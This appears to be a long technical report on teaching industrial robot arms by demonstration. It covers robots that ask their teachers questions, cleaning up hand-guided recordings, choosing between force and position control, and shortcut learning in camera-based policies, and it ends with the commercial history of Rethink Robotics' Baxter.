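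The wrong arrow was visible on the screen, and the novices could have corrected it with a few clicks. But they had tested their programs in only one layout, where the mistake made no difference, and nobody had told them the programs would have to work in others. LIRA would have stopped and asked them once the layouts diverged.

Participants used the display more than any of the editing functions, and Alexandrova and colleagues think it taught them how the robot represented a task. People who wanted a position to be independent of the objects learned to hold the gripper well away from them when saving it. The researchers also argue that a display lets users give more information, more efficiently, than they could by answering spoken questions, and lets them decide what to correct. That helps users who know what to look for, but a beginner is probably safer with a question about one doubtful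 position than with the full display.

### What a shop-floor teacher can answer

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak et al., 2010), participants found a robot more intelligent and easier to teach when it asked questions than when it only received examples. However, *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* reports that a constant stream of questions makes the interaction undesirable, and mentions a proposal to let the teacher decide when the robot may ask.

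In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (2012), Cakmak and Thomaz distinguish three kinds of question. The robot can carry out a movement and ask whether it was right, request a demonstration in a particular situation, or ask directly about a feature, such as whether the way it grips the part matters. To see what people ask, the researchers showed 12 participants filmed demonstrations of four simple tasks and invited questions. Participants asked about 41 questions each, and 82% of these were about features. When other people taught a robot that used all three kinds, 72% called the feature questions the smartest, according to Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked. Questions about whether a movement was right were the easiest to answer.

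LIRA asks this easiest kind of question, which the worker can answer just by looking at where the gripper has stopped. But each answer applies to only one place in one scene. A feature question could settle the matter for all scenes, but only if the worker understands it. Most people could not answer "Does the second axis of frame 4 matter?" Kaiser and colleagues argued in the 1990s that the user's understanding of a word should determine its meaning for the machine. Participants in the filmed-task experiment often used the objects instead of relying on words, and 62% of their questions involved handling the objects or gesturing. A robot could likewise hold a part at two distances from the bin and ask whether both are acceptable.

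How much an interruption disrupts work depends mostly on where the worker is. If the teacher is standing at the arm, a push takes a second. If the robot has to call somebody from another machine, the walk takes far longer than the push, and production may stop in the meantime. This is a strong reason to have the robot ask as many questions as possible during the teaching session, and a reason to drop questions whose answers would not change its behaviour, as LIRA does.

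Cakmak and Thomaz note that people sometimes ignore a robot's questions, especially ones they consider bad. A system that takes silence as approval would record each ignored question as a yes.

An operator may understand a question but not know the answer. Operators can usually say which fixture a part belongs in, but perhaps only the process engineer knows whether the part is allowed to pass close to a heater on the way. LIRA gives the operator no way to say "I don't know", because a push means "wrong" and waiting means "right". Adding that third answer could let the robot keep all the candidate frames until the engineer has decided. Meanwhile, the robot could go on working in any layout where all the remaining frames put the part in the same place.

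## Separating intended speed and force from accidents of teaching

People guide a robot arm slowly because showing the details correctly takes concentration, and their hands tremble. A recording therefore contains unintended pauses, wobbles and small detours, and unintended forces if the job involves contact. Extra demonstrations help with tremor but not with slowness, because people are slow every time. A method that treats consistency as a sign of intent, such as TP-GMM, would keep the slow pace.

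### A faster movement from one recording

Barekatain, Habibi and Voos (2023), in *DFL-TORO*, describe software that cleans up a single hand-guided recording before a learning method uses it. It works in four steps:

1. Store a waypoint each time the hand has moved at least 1 cm or turned at least 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), and drop the original timing.
2. Calculate the fastest way to pass exactly through every waypoint, respecting only the limits on the joints' positions and speeds.
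3. Keep the relative timing from step 2, but fit one smooth curve that may miss each waypoint by a set tolerance. Among the curves the arm can follow, choose the one with the best balance of short duration, low jerk and closeness to the recorded joint angles.
4. Replay the result for the teacher, who can slow parts of it down, and then repeat step 3.

Step 2 leaves out the limits on acceleration and jerk because the path still contains the tremor, and an arm kept within those limits would have to move very slowly around each wobble. In one reaching movement, this step cut the duration from 8.88 to 1.17 seconds but required a peak jerk of about 20,000 rad/s³, far more than the arm could produce. Step 3 reduced the peak to about 400 rad/s³ and added only 0.04 seconds.

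Cleaning the recordings of ten reaching and carrying movements on a laboratory arm cut their average duration from 11.6 to 1.5 seconds. Barekatain and colleagues then trained dynamic movement primitives, a standard way of learning a movement from one demonstration, on both the raw and the cleaned recordings. When all movements were scaled to the same duration, cleaning reduced the peak jerk of the learned movements by a factor of 4 to 33.

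The software was also tested at a production site, where one arm of an ABB robot fetched and placed a metal part and a plastic ring. The four recordings lasted 117 seconds in total, and the optimized movements took 5.1 seconds. Movements learned from the raw recordings reproduced some of the wobbles and risked hitting the mounting station and the ring's tray. These gains are relative to a person's slow demonstration, and an engineer's hand-written program would be a tougher comparison.

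### Where the tolerances come from

A single recording contains no variation from which to estimate a tolerance, so an engineer sets a default. In these tests it is 2 cm along each axis, so the hand can pass up to 3.5 cm from a waypoint diagonally. The hand has to match only the first and last waypoints exactly.

The teacher can then adjust the tolerances. The robot replays the movement at a fifth of its new speed while the teacher holds a wireless controller that works like a brake pedal. Braking slows that part of the movement and also tightens its tolerance, on the assumption that people slow down where precision matters. If c is the pressure on the brake, from 0 to 1, the tolerance in centimetres is

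1 + 4(1 − c^1.9)

Full braking sets the tolerance to 1 cm, half braking to 3.9 cm, and no braking to 5 cm, which is wider than the default. A teacher who brakes only for the last few centimetres therefore loosens the rest of the path, perhaps without realizing it. In one test, widening the tolerance from 2 to 5 cm cut the duration from 1.87 to 1.61 seconds and halved the peak jerk at the hand.

A robot often needs to move both slowly and precisely, as in a narrow passage. But it has to carry an open cup of solvent slowly even across an empty bench, where the exact path matters little. The brake has no setting for motion that is slow but not precise, and even its tightest setting is far too loose for an insertion.

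### When slowness is part of the job

In gluing, the robot's speed determines how much glue it leaves along the joint. A nozzle that releases 100 mm³ of glue per second and moves at 20 mm/s leaves a bead with a cross-section of 100/20 = 5 mm². At eight times the speed, the cross-section shrinks to about 0.6 mm², and the joint may fail. An optimizer that treats all slowness as an accident of teaching would shorten the cycle time, the time the robot needs per part, but leave too little glue.

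Restoring the recorded timing wouldn't help much, because a hand-guided nozzle varies in speed, which makes the bead uneven. The brake has a similar weakness, since the operator slows the robot by feel. It is better to set the seam speed to 20 mm/s and optimize only the movements to and from the seam.

Pauses need the same treatment. When a worker presses a part against fresh adhesive for five seconds, the hand isn't moving and creates no waypoints, so the pause disappears in step 1. The teacher cannot restore it with the brake, because the brake never stops the robot completely.

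### Forces that nobody intended

When a worker guides a robot by hand, the worker's push mixes with the contact force. *Development and Application of a Tandem Force Sensor* (Zhang, Chen and Zhang, 2020) describes two ways to separate them. The robot can repeat the movement without the worker and measure the contact force during the repeat, or it can carry two sensors, one for the worker's hand and one for the tool.

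Even a clean measurement may not show the force the worker meant to apply. In *Optimizing Force Signals from Human Demonstrations of In-Contact Motions* (Hartwig, Viessmann and Henrich, 2025), ten people guided a robot arm while trying to press with set forces of up to 15 newtons, and a display showed them how far off they were. They typically touched the surface too fast and bounced off, which left a spike in the recording. Holding the force steady was much harder when they also had to move the arm along a line or a circle.

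Hartwig and colleagues removed the spikes and tested several filters. For pressing on one spot, one filter worked best when it removed fluctuations faster than 6.5 per second. For circles, it worked best when it removed anything faster than one fluctuation in ten seconds, which leaves little more than the average force. Filtering brought the recordings at most about 20% closer to the intended force, so most of the error remained. They could tune the filters only because they knew the intended force, and anyone in a factory who knows it can type it in directly.

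If nobody knows how much force a task needs, a worker can demonstrate the force separately. In *Imitation Learning of Positional and Force Skills Demonstrated via Kinesthetic Teaching*, Kormushev, Calinon and Caldwell first taught a robot arm to iron by guiding it along the path by hand. The arm then repeated the path while the teacher added the force through a haptic device, a handle that pushes back against the hand.

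### Why a recorded position fails at a hole

Suppose a peg fits its hole with 0.1 mm to spare, and the hole has shifted by 0.5 mm since the demonstration. An arm that controls only position goes to the old spot, lands on the rim and keeps pushing towards the recorded depth. If the arm yields 1 mm per 100 newtons and the recorded depth is 5 mm further down, it pushes with up to 500 newtons. Measuring the fixture again with a camera reduces the error, but the peg still lands on the rim if the measurement is off by a few tenths of a millimetre.

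Hybrid force/position control avoids this by controlling force along some axes and position along the others. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey, gives the general form:

u = F(S₂e_F) + P(S₁e), with S₁ = I − S₂

Here e is the difference between the desired and the actual position, e_F is the corresponding difference in force, and F and P turn these errors into a command u for the arm. S₂ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every axis on which the arm controls force and a 0 for the rest. I is the identity matrix, so S₁ has the ones and zeros swapped, and the arm controls either position or force on each axis, never both.

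If position control and force control acted on the same axis, they could work against each other. Kormushev and colleagues describe how this happens when the table is lower than it was during teaching. The position control pulls the hand up towards the old height, which reduces the pressure on the table. With a stiffness of 400 N/m and a table 10 mm lower, the upward pull is 4 newtons, so an intended force of 10 newtons becomes 6.

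For the peg, let the z axis run along the hole and the x and y axes sideways. Leaving rotation aside, an engineer might choose these settings:

| Stage | Along the hole | Sideways | Diagonal of S₂ (x, y, z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through the air | Position | Position | 0, 0, 0 |
| Searching for the hole | Force: 10 N | Position: a small spiral | 0, 0, 1 |
| Sliding in | Position: slow advance | Force: 0 N | 1, 1, 0 |
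| Seating the peg | Force: 30 N | Force: 0 N | 1, 1, 1 |

During the search, the peg presses on the surface with 10 newtons regardless of the surface's exact height. Once the peg has entered, a sideways force target of zero newtons lets the walls push it into alignment, so the half-millimetre shift no longer matters. Commercial robots offer this kind of control, but according to *A Method for Constraint Inference Using Pose and Wrench Measurements* (2020), someone has to work out the axes and settings by hand.

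### Choosing force or position from demonstrations

Pais Ureche, Umezawa and colleagues, in *Task Parametrization Using Continuous Constraints Extracted from Human Demonstrations*, propose a rule for making this choice automatically. A quantity probably matters if it changes a lot within each demonstration and does so in the same way every time. For each axis, the software therefore scores force and position by

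score = variance within a time window − variance across demonstrations

It first normalizes the variances, so that newtons and metres are comparable, and then controls whichever quantity scores higher.

In a hypothetical example of the last row of the table, the force along the hole rises as the peg seats, in much the same way in every recording. Its variance is 0.8 within the window and 0.1 across recordings, so its score is 0.7. The hand's height hardly changes during this second but differs between recordings because the pegs differ in length. Its variances are 0.1 and 0.3, which give a score of −0.2, so the software correctly chooses force.

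The peg cannot move sideways and the worker hardly pushes in that direction, so all the variances are close to zero. Both scores are also close to zero, and noise determines which is higher. Pais Ureche and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not directly apply where a lack of change matters, such as when the force on one axis must stay at zero, as it must for the peg. Suomalainen and Kyrki (2017) address this gap for assembly work with a method that learns from one or more demonstrations which axes must yield.

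The rule works better when the force changes noticeably. Pais Ureche and colleagues gave an arm 18 demonstrations of grating vegetables, with the grater and a bowl in different places. The software chose position control for reaching the grater and force control on the vertical axis for grating. When the arm replayed only the recorded positions, 12% of its passes over the blade succeeded. Letting it yield like a spring of fixed stiffness during replay raised this to 52.5%, while the learned controller succeeded in 88% of passes (22 of 25). The comparison somewhat favors the learned controller, because each replay used only one demonstration.

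Other rules make different assumptions. *Learning Task Constraints from Demonstration for Hybrid Force/Position Control* (Conkey and Hermans, 2018) continually turns the force-controlled axis to follow the demonstrated force. This suits stirring in a bowl, where the direction keeps changing, but if the worker leaned the peg against one wall, the robot would learn to lean too. *ForceMimic* (2024) switches to hybrid control when the predicted force stays above 6 newtons, so a job that needs a steady 4 newtons would never trigger the switch.

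A robot can also learn by trial and error when to control force and when to control position. In *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026), a robot that learned this way broke up to five times fewer fragile pegs than one that controlled only position.

### Adjusting the stiffness

Impedance control allows a compromise by making the arm behave like a spring. The arm pushes towards its target with a force equal to its stiffness times its distance from the target. High stiffness on an axis comes close to position control, while low stiffness lets the arm yield. In their manufacturing roadmap, Barekatain and colleagues recommend impedance control for jobs such as grinding, where both the path and the force matter.

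*VIDP*, short for Variable Impedance Diffusion Policy, infers the arm's stiffness from positions alone. People demonstrated each task more than 300 times with a hand-held gripper, without a force sensor. The software uses a version of TP-GMM that also separates movements passing through the same place in opposite directions. It makes the arm stiffest where the demonstrated positions vary least, within limits the engineer sets. A diffusion policy, a neural network that repeatedly refines random numbers into a movement, then learns to predict the movement and the stiffness from camera images and the hand's recent positions.

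The researchers compared this with the same kind of network at a fixed stiffness of 1,200 N/m or 400 N/m. Each version attempted each task 20 times, in varying layouts.

| Successful attempts | VIDP | Always stiff | Always soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 80% | 80% | 15% |
| Fitting a band around a pulley | 70% | 35% | 40% |
| Routing a cable through three hooks | 75% | 0% | 60% |

With 20 attempts each, the difference between 75% and 60% could easily be due to chance, but only VIDP did reasonably well at all three tasks. On the peg task, VIDP tied with the stiff arm. It kept the sideways stiffness high and lowered the stiffness along the hole, which reduced peak forces even among successful insertions.

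This setting makes the arm stiff sideways, whereas the one in the earlier table lets the peg yield sideways as it slides in. The hole's walls had kept the peg centred in every demonstration, and the software treated that consistency as a need for precision. High sideways stiffness works if the camera locates the hole accurately. If it doesn't, the arm presses the peg against the rim. Wiping a table would be worse, because the tabletop keeps the hand at a constant height, so the arm would become stiff vertically, the one direction in which it should yield. A force sensor would detect the contact, but VIDP's main attraction is that it doesn't need one.

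The low stiffness along the hole may also come partly from how it is calculated. A Gaussian that covers a stretch of movement is usually longest in the direction of travel, whatever the worker intended, and for a peg that happens to be the right direction to yield.

### What to state outright

A hand-guided recording leaves out four things that someone should enter before the robot runs at full speed:

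- Cycle time: the recording shows only the worker's pace. Enter the time available per part, any speed that the process requires and the length of any pause.
- Permitted force: the recording shows the force the worker used, not the force that would break the part. Murugan, Zhao and Duan (2026), in *Force2Act*, report that robots which learn force from demonstrations fail when a job needs more than they were shown. Their own system increases the force with the load, which makes an upper limit more important. Enter a maximum for each axis and what the arm should do when it reaches it. Limits that protect people are a separate matter.
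- Tolerance: a single path has no width. Enter the permitted deviation in millimetres and degrees for each part of the movement, including the parts where the worker has no complaints.
- Forbidden regions: a good recording stays out of them, but it also stays out of a great deal of harmless space. DFL-TORO's optimizer checks the arm's limits and the tolerances, not obstacles, so a shortcut within tolerance can still hit a clamp. Enter each region in the frame of the object it surrounds.

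## Learning from camera images, where almost anything could matter

TP-GMM weighs only the frames that somebody has listed, and a skill has only the slots its designer gave it. An image-based policy needs no such list, and nobody has to measure the fixture or model the parts. A policy is the learned rule that determines a robot's next action from what it senses. Here it is a neural network that takes in camera images, usually with the arm's joint angles, and produces the next stretch of movement. During training, the software compares the network's output with what the arm did at the same moment in the recording and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

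A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 colour values, and the network can learn to use any pattern in them as a cue. It may respond to the outline of the part, but also to a shadow, the colour of a tray or the angle of the camera. Unlike with candidate frames, an engineer has no list of these cues to check.

### Cues that work only during teaching

Suppose a robot has to sort steel brackets into the left tray and brass ones into the right. A worker records 50 demonstrations with steel in the morning, when the sun comes through a skylight, and 50 with brass in the evening under lamps. Both the metal and the light predict the correct tray perfectly in these recordings. A policy that sorts by brightness would reproduce all 100 demonstrations and pass every test with steel in the morning and brass in the evening. But it would put brass brackets in the steel tray if they arrived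 in the morning.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines shortcut learning as a policy's reliance on features irrelevant to the task. The paper divides what the robot observes into relevant factors u, such as the metal, and irrelevant factors v, such as the light. The right action depends only on u. A policy has learned a shortcut if its action also depends on v, which can happen whenever u and v are not independent in the training data.

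To measure the link between u and v, they use normalized mutual information, which is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each fully determines the other. For two equally large sets of recordings with no values in common, it is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of u and v within the two sets, measured in bits. In the bracket example, neither the metal nor the light varies within a session, so C is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common kinds of light in each session, C is 4 and the result falls to 0.5.

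Even then, if no kind of light occurs in both sessions, the metal can still be identified from the light every time. The shortcut is only more complicated, which may make it harder to learn. Recording both metals equally often in both kinds of light removes the link.

In simulation, Xing and colleagues found that more variety within each set reduced shortcuts, but only if the factors varied independently. When they raised the number of camera viewpoints from 2 to 10 and gave each task its own viewpoint, success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero. Filming from many angles can therefore make the robot perform worse unless the worker films each task from several of them.

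They also tested this on a real arm with π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes a written instruction as well as pictures. They trained it further on recordings of one object from camera position A and another from position B, then asked it for the second object with the camera in position A. It succeeded in 20% of trials and often carried out the instruction it had been trained on from that position instead. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, it succeeded in 75% of trials and no longer used the shortcut. Using software to generate the missing views of the original recordings raised success from 20% to 55%.

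Using the third object worked even though the new recordings showed neither of the original objects from the other position. This suggests that in a factory with two stations, recording one shared part at both might give much of the benefit of recording every part at both.

### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers often compare VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in object positions too small to see. A policy can therefore score well by memorizing.

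Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in *LIBERO-Plus*, changing seven aspects of these tasks separately. They then trained one of the models, a version of OpenVLA-OFT that succeeded in 97.6% of the standard tasks, on more than 20,000 additional recordings from varied scenes.

| What changed | Success before the extra training | Success after it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 55.6% | 92.8% |
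| Starting pose of the arm | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Light | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Objects added or moved | 68.7% | 77.6% |

Some of the camera changes were drastic, such as doubling the camera's distance, so knocking a factory camera would probably hurt performance less. The extra training helped most with camera changes and little with changes in starting pose. The training and test scenes varied in the same seven ways, so the gains do not show how the policy would handle any other kind of change, such as a colleague's sleeve in the picture.

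A camera on the wrist also helped. It moves with the hand, so its view of a part during grasping stays much the same. In tests with a changed external camera, the version of the model with a wrist camera succeeded 56.4% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the version without one.

Newer models have fixed some of these weaknesses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success with changed starting poses, but only 60.9% with changed cameras and 58.4% with changed layouts.

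Changing the layout of a scene can reveal what a policy has learned about an object. Fei and colleagues found that adding unfamiliar objects barely affected several models, while moving the target object sharply reduced success. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for where the bottle usually stood. In effect, the policy had learned a waypoint relative to the robot's base, even though its camera showed the empty spot.

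### Colour, shape and background

Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, tested whether policies confuse objects that look alike. They trained a policy on 100 simulated demonstrations of putting an object into a container, with nothing else in view, then added other objects and containers to the scene. Without these additions, the policy succeeded in 99.7% of attempts.

With three other objects of the target's colour on the table, the policy picked up the right one in only 39% of attempts. When it did, it almost always completed the task. With two other containers of the same shape as the right one, it picked up the right object in 97.5% of attempts but placed it correctly in only 34%. The policy had evidently learned to choose objects mainly by colour and containers mainly by shape. As with the single green ball, nothing in the demonstrations distinguished the target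 from other objects of its colour.

On a real UR3e, a small arm from Universal Robots, the policy succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts in a clean scene. Among look-alikes, it succeeded in none of 20, while a modified version succeeded in 13 of 20. The researchers had pasted pictures of other objects into the modified version's training images, trained part of its network to focus on whichever object mattered at each stage, and given it a cropped picture of the target. The original policy had no such picture to indicate the intended object. But in simulation, pasting in the other objects alone raised success among look-alikes from 39.5% to 100% when the container stayed in one place, and from 14% to 64% when it moved.

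Removing demonstrations sometimes helps. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book off a shelf. It had to pull the book sideways if nothing lay on top, but vertically if another book did, because a sideways pull would make the upper book fall.

Both movements were equally common in the recordings, but sideways pulls occurred more often in front of a white background. When tested against white, the policy often pulled sideways when it should not have, and it succeeded in 44% of attempts. The software used 25 trial runs to estimate which recordings had contributed to the failures, then removed half of the recordings, mainly sideways pulls against white. A policy trained on the rest succeeded in 84% of attempts.

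*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) points out that more data reduces shortcuts only when it adds the relevant variation, so collecting more of the same recordings would not have had this effect.

### Adding an instruction

A written instruction could immediately clear up what a demonstration leaves ambiguous, such as whether the teacher means "any ball" or "any object". But it helps only if it affects what the policy does.

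Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, and its success on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success dropped to nearly zero because the models tended to carry out the original task. Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with random letters, and the arm made almost the same movement.

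This probably happened because the scene alone was enough to identify the task during training. The instruction and the scene always changed together, like the bin and the fixture on the bolted bench, so the policy could ignore either one. The remedy is also similar. Recording different tasks in the same scene leaves only the instruction to distinguish them.

Further training on the robot does not necessarily stop a policy from relying on irrelevant cues. In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026), two-armed robots packed groceries named in an instruction. A policy trained on standard demonstrations relied on irrelevant cues both before and after further training on the robot. A policy that started from the paper's own training data packed an unnamed item in 3 of 20 trials before the further training and in none afterwards.

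### Key images from a demonstration

General-purpose AI models that accept images and text can also use a demonstration included in their instructions, without any training on the task. This is called in-context learning. A full recording is usually too long to include, so the software has to select images from it.

*Next-Manip* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) keeps the first and last images, along with those just before the gripper opens or closes and just before the hand starts or stops. It also keeps an image wherever the path bends far from a straight line. Each image is paired with the hand's next target position and the gripper's next state. A general model, GPT-6 Astra, uses this summary to plan and to recover from errors, while a faster policy handles the movements it has already learned.

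This selection preserves the order of the steps and would keep a wide detour around a painted edge. But it stores each target as an absolute position, so the model must still infer from the images whether that position should be relative to the fixture or the bin.

*In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much different kinds of demonstration help. GPT-6 Astra received an instruction, current camera images and sometimes a demonstration, then chose the arm's movements one at a time. Separate software checked that the arm could carry out each movement. The model had three attempts at every combination.

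| Task | Instruction only | With a video | With a video and recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a red towel | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Not tested |
| Pick up a notebook | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Not tested |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Remove and reinsert a plug | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 or 0 of 3 |

The videos showed a person for the first two tasks and a robot for the others. For the plug task with recorded actions, the paper reports two successes in its table but none in its text, so only the bottle cap result supports adding actions.

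Three attempts per task is a small sample, but across the first three tasks, none of the nine attempts without a video succeeded, compared with six of nine with one. The instruction already named the goal, so the videos probably helped mostly with how to reach it, and the experiment does not show that the model can infer an unstated goal.

The model also had to infer what happened between the selected images. The bottle demonstration had only 13 images, compared with 205 samples of recorded actions. With the images alone, the arm's tilting of the bottle matched the demonstration less closely. Even successful approaches were slow, and the towel took about 19 minutes on average. The two arms also collided repeatedly, which Cheng and colleagues take as evidence that the existing safeguards are not enough for unsupervised use.

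A single picture of the desired result can also work. Given one, the robot arranged blocks and fruit correctly in all six attempts. In preliminary comparisons, Cheng and colleagues saw the robot match the layout more closely with the picture than without it, but they give no success rates for the runs without it. Such a picture shows where things should end up, but not how far off they can acceptably be.

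### What a flawless demonstration leaves out

A clean recording contains no failed grasp, so it doesn't show how to notice one or recover from it. In *Learning from Physical Experience*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra two demonstrations of folding a towel. After the clean one, the robot grasped the near corners, retried the fold and eventually gave up. After the one that included a recovery from an error, it checked that it had caught the edge, pulled the towel closer and inspected the fold.

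People could also correct the robot in words while it worked. In another task, it moved its hand back 4.4 cm after a request to move backward, and it followed "up, then right" in the correct order. These individual examples show that such corrections can work, but not how reliably.

Giving the model a record of the robot's earlier actions and their results made a larger measurable difference. Over 12 tasks, the model succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts without this record and 19 of 36 with it. Adding a planner and a store of lessons from earlier attempts raised the number of successes to 23 of 36.

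### Separating the intention from the progress

*RoboDemo* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) stores the demonstration and the robot's progress in separate memories. Before the robot moves, the software saves a summary of the demonstration video. This summary stays fixed, so a slip during the task cannot overwrite it. The software updates the second memory, which tracks progress, after every action. The policy uses the summary first, then adjusts its plan to the progress so far.

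The researchers tested this on simulated household tasks, sometimes changing the objects' positions, appearance or function. With 15 training tasks, the success rate on five of them was 62% without a demonstration, 73% when both kinds of information shared one memory, and 89.5% when they were kept in separate memories consulted in order. Averaged over three sizes of training set, the version with separate memories succeeded 90.7% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the best competitor.

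On five tasks outside the training set, average success fell to 11.5%, although the robot received a suitable human demonstration of each. The success rate was 47.5% for folding a box and averaged 2.5% for the other four tasks. Another system, Zero-WAM, reached 22%.

For familiar tasks, replacing the human's video with a similar robot video from the training data made almost no difference (90.0% instead of 89.5%). Together, these results suggest that the demonstration mainly helps the policy identify a task it has already learned, and is much less effective at showing it how to do a new one.

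Irrelevant cues also remained a problem. A humanoid robot tidied small objects into a rack in 90% of 50 trials under the original conditions, but in 76% with a different tabletop background and 46% under different lighting, although the demonstration specified the task equally well in all three cases.

### Image-trained skills in factories

Micropsi Industries sells MIRAI, a controller that lets an industrial robot correct its movements from camera images. The company's *We believe in learning* reports that manufacturers have used MIRAI and that the company is now considering laboratory automation and logistics. An undated article, Today's Medical Developments' *Micropsi Industries*, quotes the claim that MIRAI is "working 24/7 in the factories of our customers". These are the seller's statements and do not establish how many installations are running today.

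According to Micropsi Industries' *AI motion-guidance*, a camera records the scene while the user demonstrates the action, and a cloud service turns the images into a skill. The user tests the skill and refines it with further training. The skill handles one part of a larger job, such as picking or insertion, so the rest can remain an ordinary program with stated coordinate frames. RoboticsTomorrow's *Micropsi Industries’ AI-powered robot controller is now hardware agnostic* (2023) puts the training time at a few days and lists Universal Robots and FANUC as compatible, with KUKA to follow.

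Users are advised to keep some conditions constant and record variation in others. Micropsi Industries' manual *MIRAI UX1 AI robot* warns that changing the camera's focus or aperture will break every skill trained with the old settings. It also tells users to guide the robot along its whole path and check that the light is always sufficient. The Robot Report explains that a skill shared between robots needs little or no extra training if the sites have identical conditions, including lighting and background. Recordings from several installations can cover small differences between sites.

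That matches the recommendation by Xing and colleagues to fix what is hard to vary and vary the rest systematically. But pooling recordings can create a new shortcut. If one site records only steel housings and another only aluminium ones, the robot can learn to tell the material from the background. Each site should record both materials, or at least share some parts with the other.

Vision Systems Design's *Micropsi Industries Launches Updated AI-vision Software for Robotics* (2024) reports that MIRAI 2, the software's second version, does not need controlled light. A buyer should still test it with each kind of part under each kind of light in the factory, including daylight and lamps.

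Some products that learn from workers do not rely on images in this way. *Back to school* (King, 2026) describes RoboTwin, a Czech company whose handheld devices capture a worker's movements and turn them into a robot program. A shadow cannot become a false cue in a program based only on movements, but someone still has to determine which object each movement applies to.

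## What factories have reported

Baxter, a two-armed robot launched in 2012, was one of the best-known attempts to sell factories a machine that any worker could teach by demonstration. Its maker, Rethink Robotics (2012), used the slogan "Robots with Common Sense". Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, co-founded the company in 2008. Rethink priced Baxter at $22,000 and aimed it at small and medium-sized manufacturers that had never been able to afford a robot.

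### What Rethink meant by common sense

In its launch announcement, Rethink Robotics gave an example of common sense in which Baxter drops an object and gets another one before trying to finish the task. In *Interview With The Creators Of Baxter* (Wong, 2013), the company's head of marketing went further and promised a robot that "knows what you want and does what you expect", but his examples were similar. He said Baxter could carry on after a missed pick-up, adjust to the height of a table and detect the speed of a conveyor belt.

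In these examples, the robot recovers from a disturbance when the goal is already clear. Anyone who teaches a robot to put parts in a box wants it to be holding a part when it reaches the box, so Rethink could build in that rule once for all its customers. It could not do the same for preferences that differ between customers, such as whether a part belongs at a fixed spot on the table or next to the fixture.

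### How a worker trained Baxter

MIT Technology Review's *This Robot Could Transform Manufacturing* describes how workers trained the robot Baxter. A worker taught it to recognize an object by holding the object in front of one of its cameras. To teach an action, the worker moved one of Baxter's arms by hand and used dials on the forearm to choose from a set of preprogrammed actions.

A Rethink patent gives more detail. Blumberg, Brooks and colleagues (2015), in *Training and operating industrial robots*, describe several possible designs, so the robots that customers bought may have differed. In one version, a worker teaches a pick-up as follows:

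1. Select "pick up" from a list on the robot's screen and move the arm above the object.
2. Check the outline that the camera software draws around the object, and confirm it with a button on the robot's wrist.
3. Show the robot how to grasp the object by positioning the gripper and opening or closing its fingers.

After the second step, the software stores the object's appearance and sets the pick-up location to the place where the worker showed it.

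Each task is a template with slots, much like the skills described earlier. The worker fills some slots, the cameras fill others, and the designers supply default values for some of the rest. For example, the stacking template has a default limit of 25 objects. The worker can change any value that doesn't suit the job.

The software resolves some ambiguities before the worker touches the robot. It identifies objects by appearance, so it cannot distinguish between identical-looking cups. A worker who shows it one cup therefore teaches it to pick up any cup of that kind, which is nearly always what the manufacturer wants.

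Defaults are riskier when factories need different settings. In the patent, the robot can stop and ask for a value it needs if the slot is empty. A default fills the slot, so the robot does not ask. If a shelf can hold only 20 boxes, the worker has to notice the default limit of 25 and lower it. A default frame carries the same risk, because the software can store a place relative to the robot, to an object the cameras recognize or to a printed marker.

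Rethink's team also dropped speech and touchscreens from the training after visiting factories, according to MIT News' *Professor emeritus Rodney Brooks refines the sequel to iRobot*, because factories are noisy and workers often wear gloves. A robot that asks its teacher questions would have to work around the same noise and gloves.

### What customers said about it

Early reactions to Baxter were good. The president of Vanguard Plastics, a small manufacturer in Connecticut, told MIT Technology Review that his shipping and receiving staff had no trouble programming the robot to move parts from a conveyor to a table. Each of the company's 24 conventional robots took up to a day to program. However, Vanguard's Baxter was on loan from Rethink, which had lent it about two months earlier.

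Rethink Robotics had sold hundreds of its Baxter robots by August 2013 but closed in October 2018. A journalist later interviewed four customers for ASME's *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*, and only one still used its Rethink robots. Rapid-Line, a metal fabricator in Michigan, had bought two Baxters in 2015 to load and unload computer-controlled cutting machines. The robots missed their marks because they were not precise enough, and staff spent a lot of time troubleshooting. Rapid-Line sold them when orders for the part they helped make fell. Another customer never used its robot because the intended job disappeared, and a third reorganized its operation.

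The remaining user, Cox Container in Alabama, had a Sawyer, Rethink's more precise one-armed model. The plant manager was happy with its performance, but he had to get the gripper from a local machine shop, and Rethink could not help when a software upgrade failed.

Rapid-Line's complaint was about the arm itself. Baxter's joints had springs between the motors and the arm. The springs softened collisions, let the robot measure force, and allowed Rethink to use cheaper motors and gearboxes, but they made the arm less accurate. Brooks admitted in 2012 that Baxter was a poor choice for precision tasks. Better teaching would not have helped, because an inaccurate arm misses even when the target is clear.

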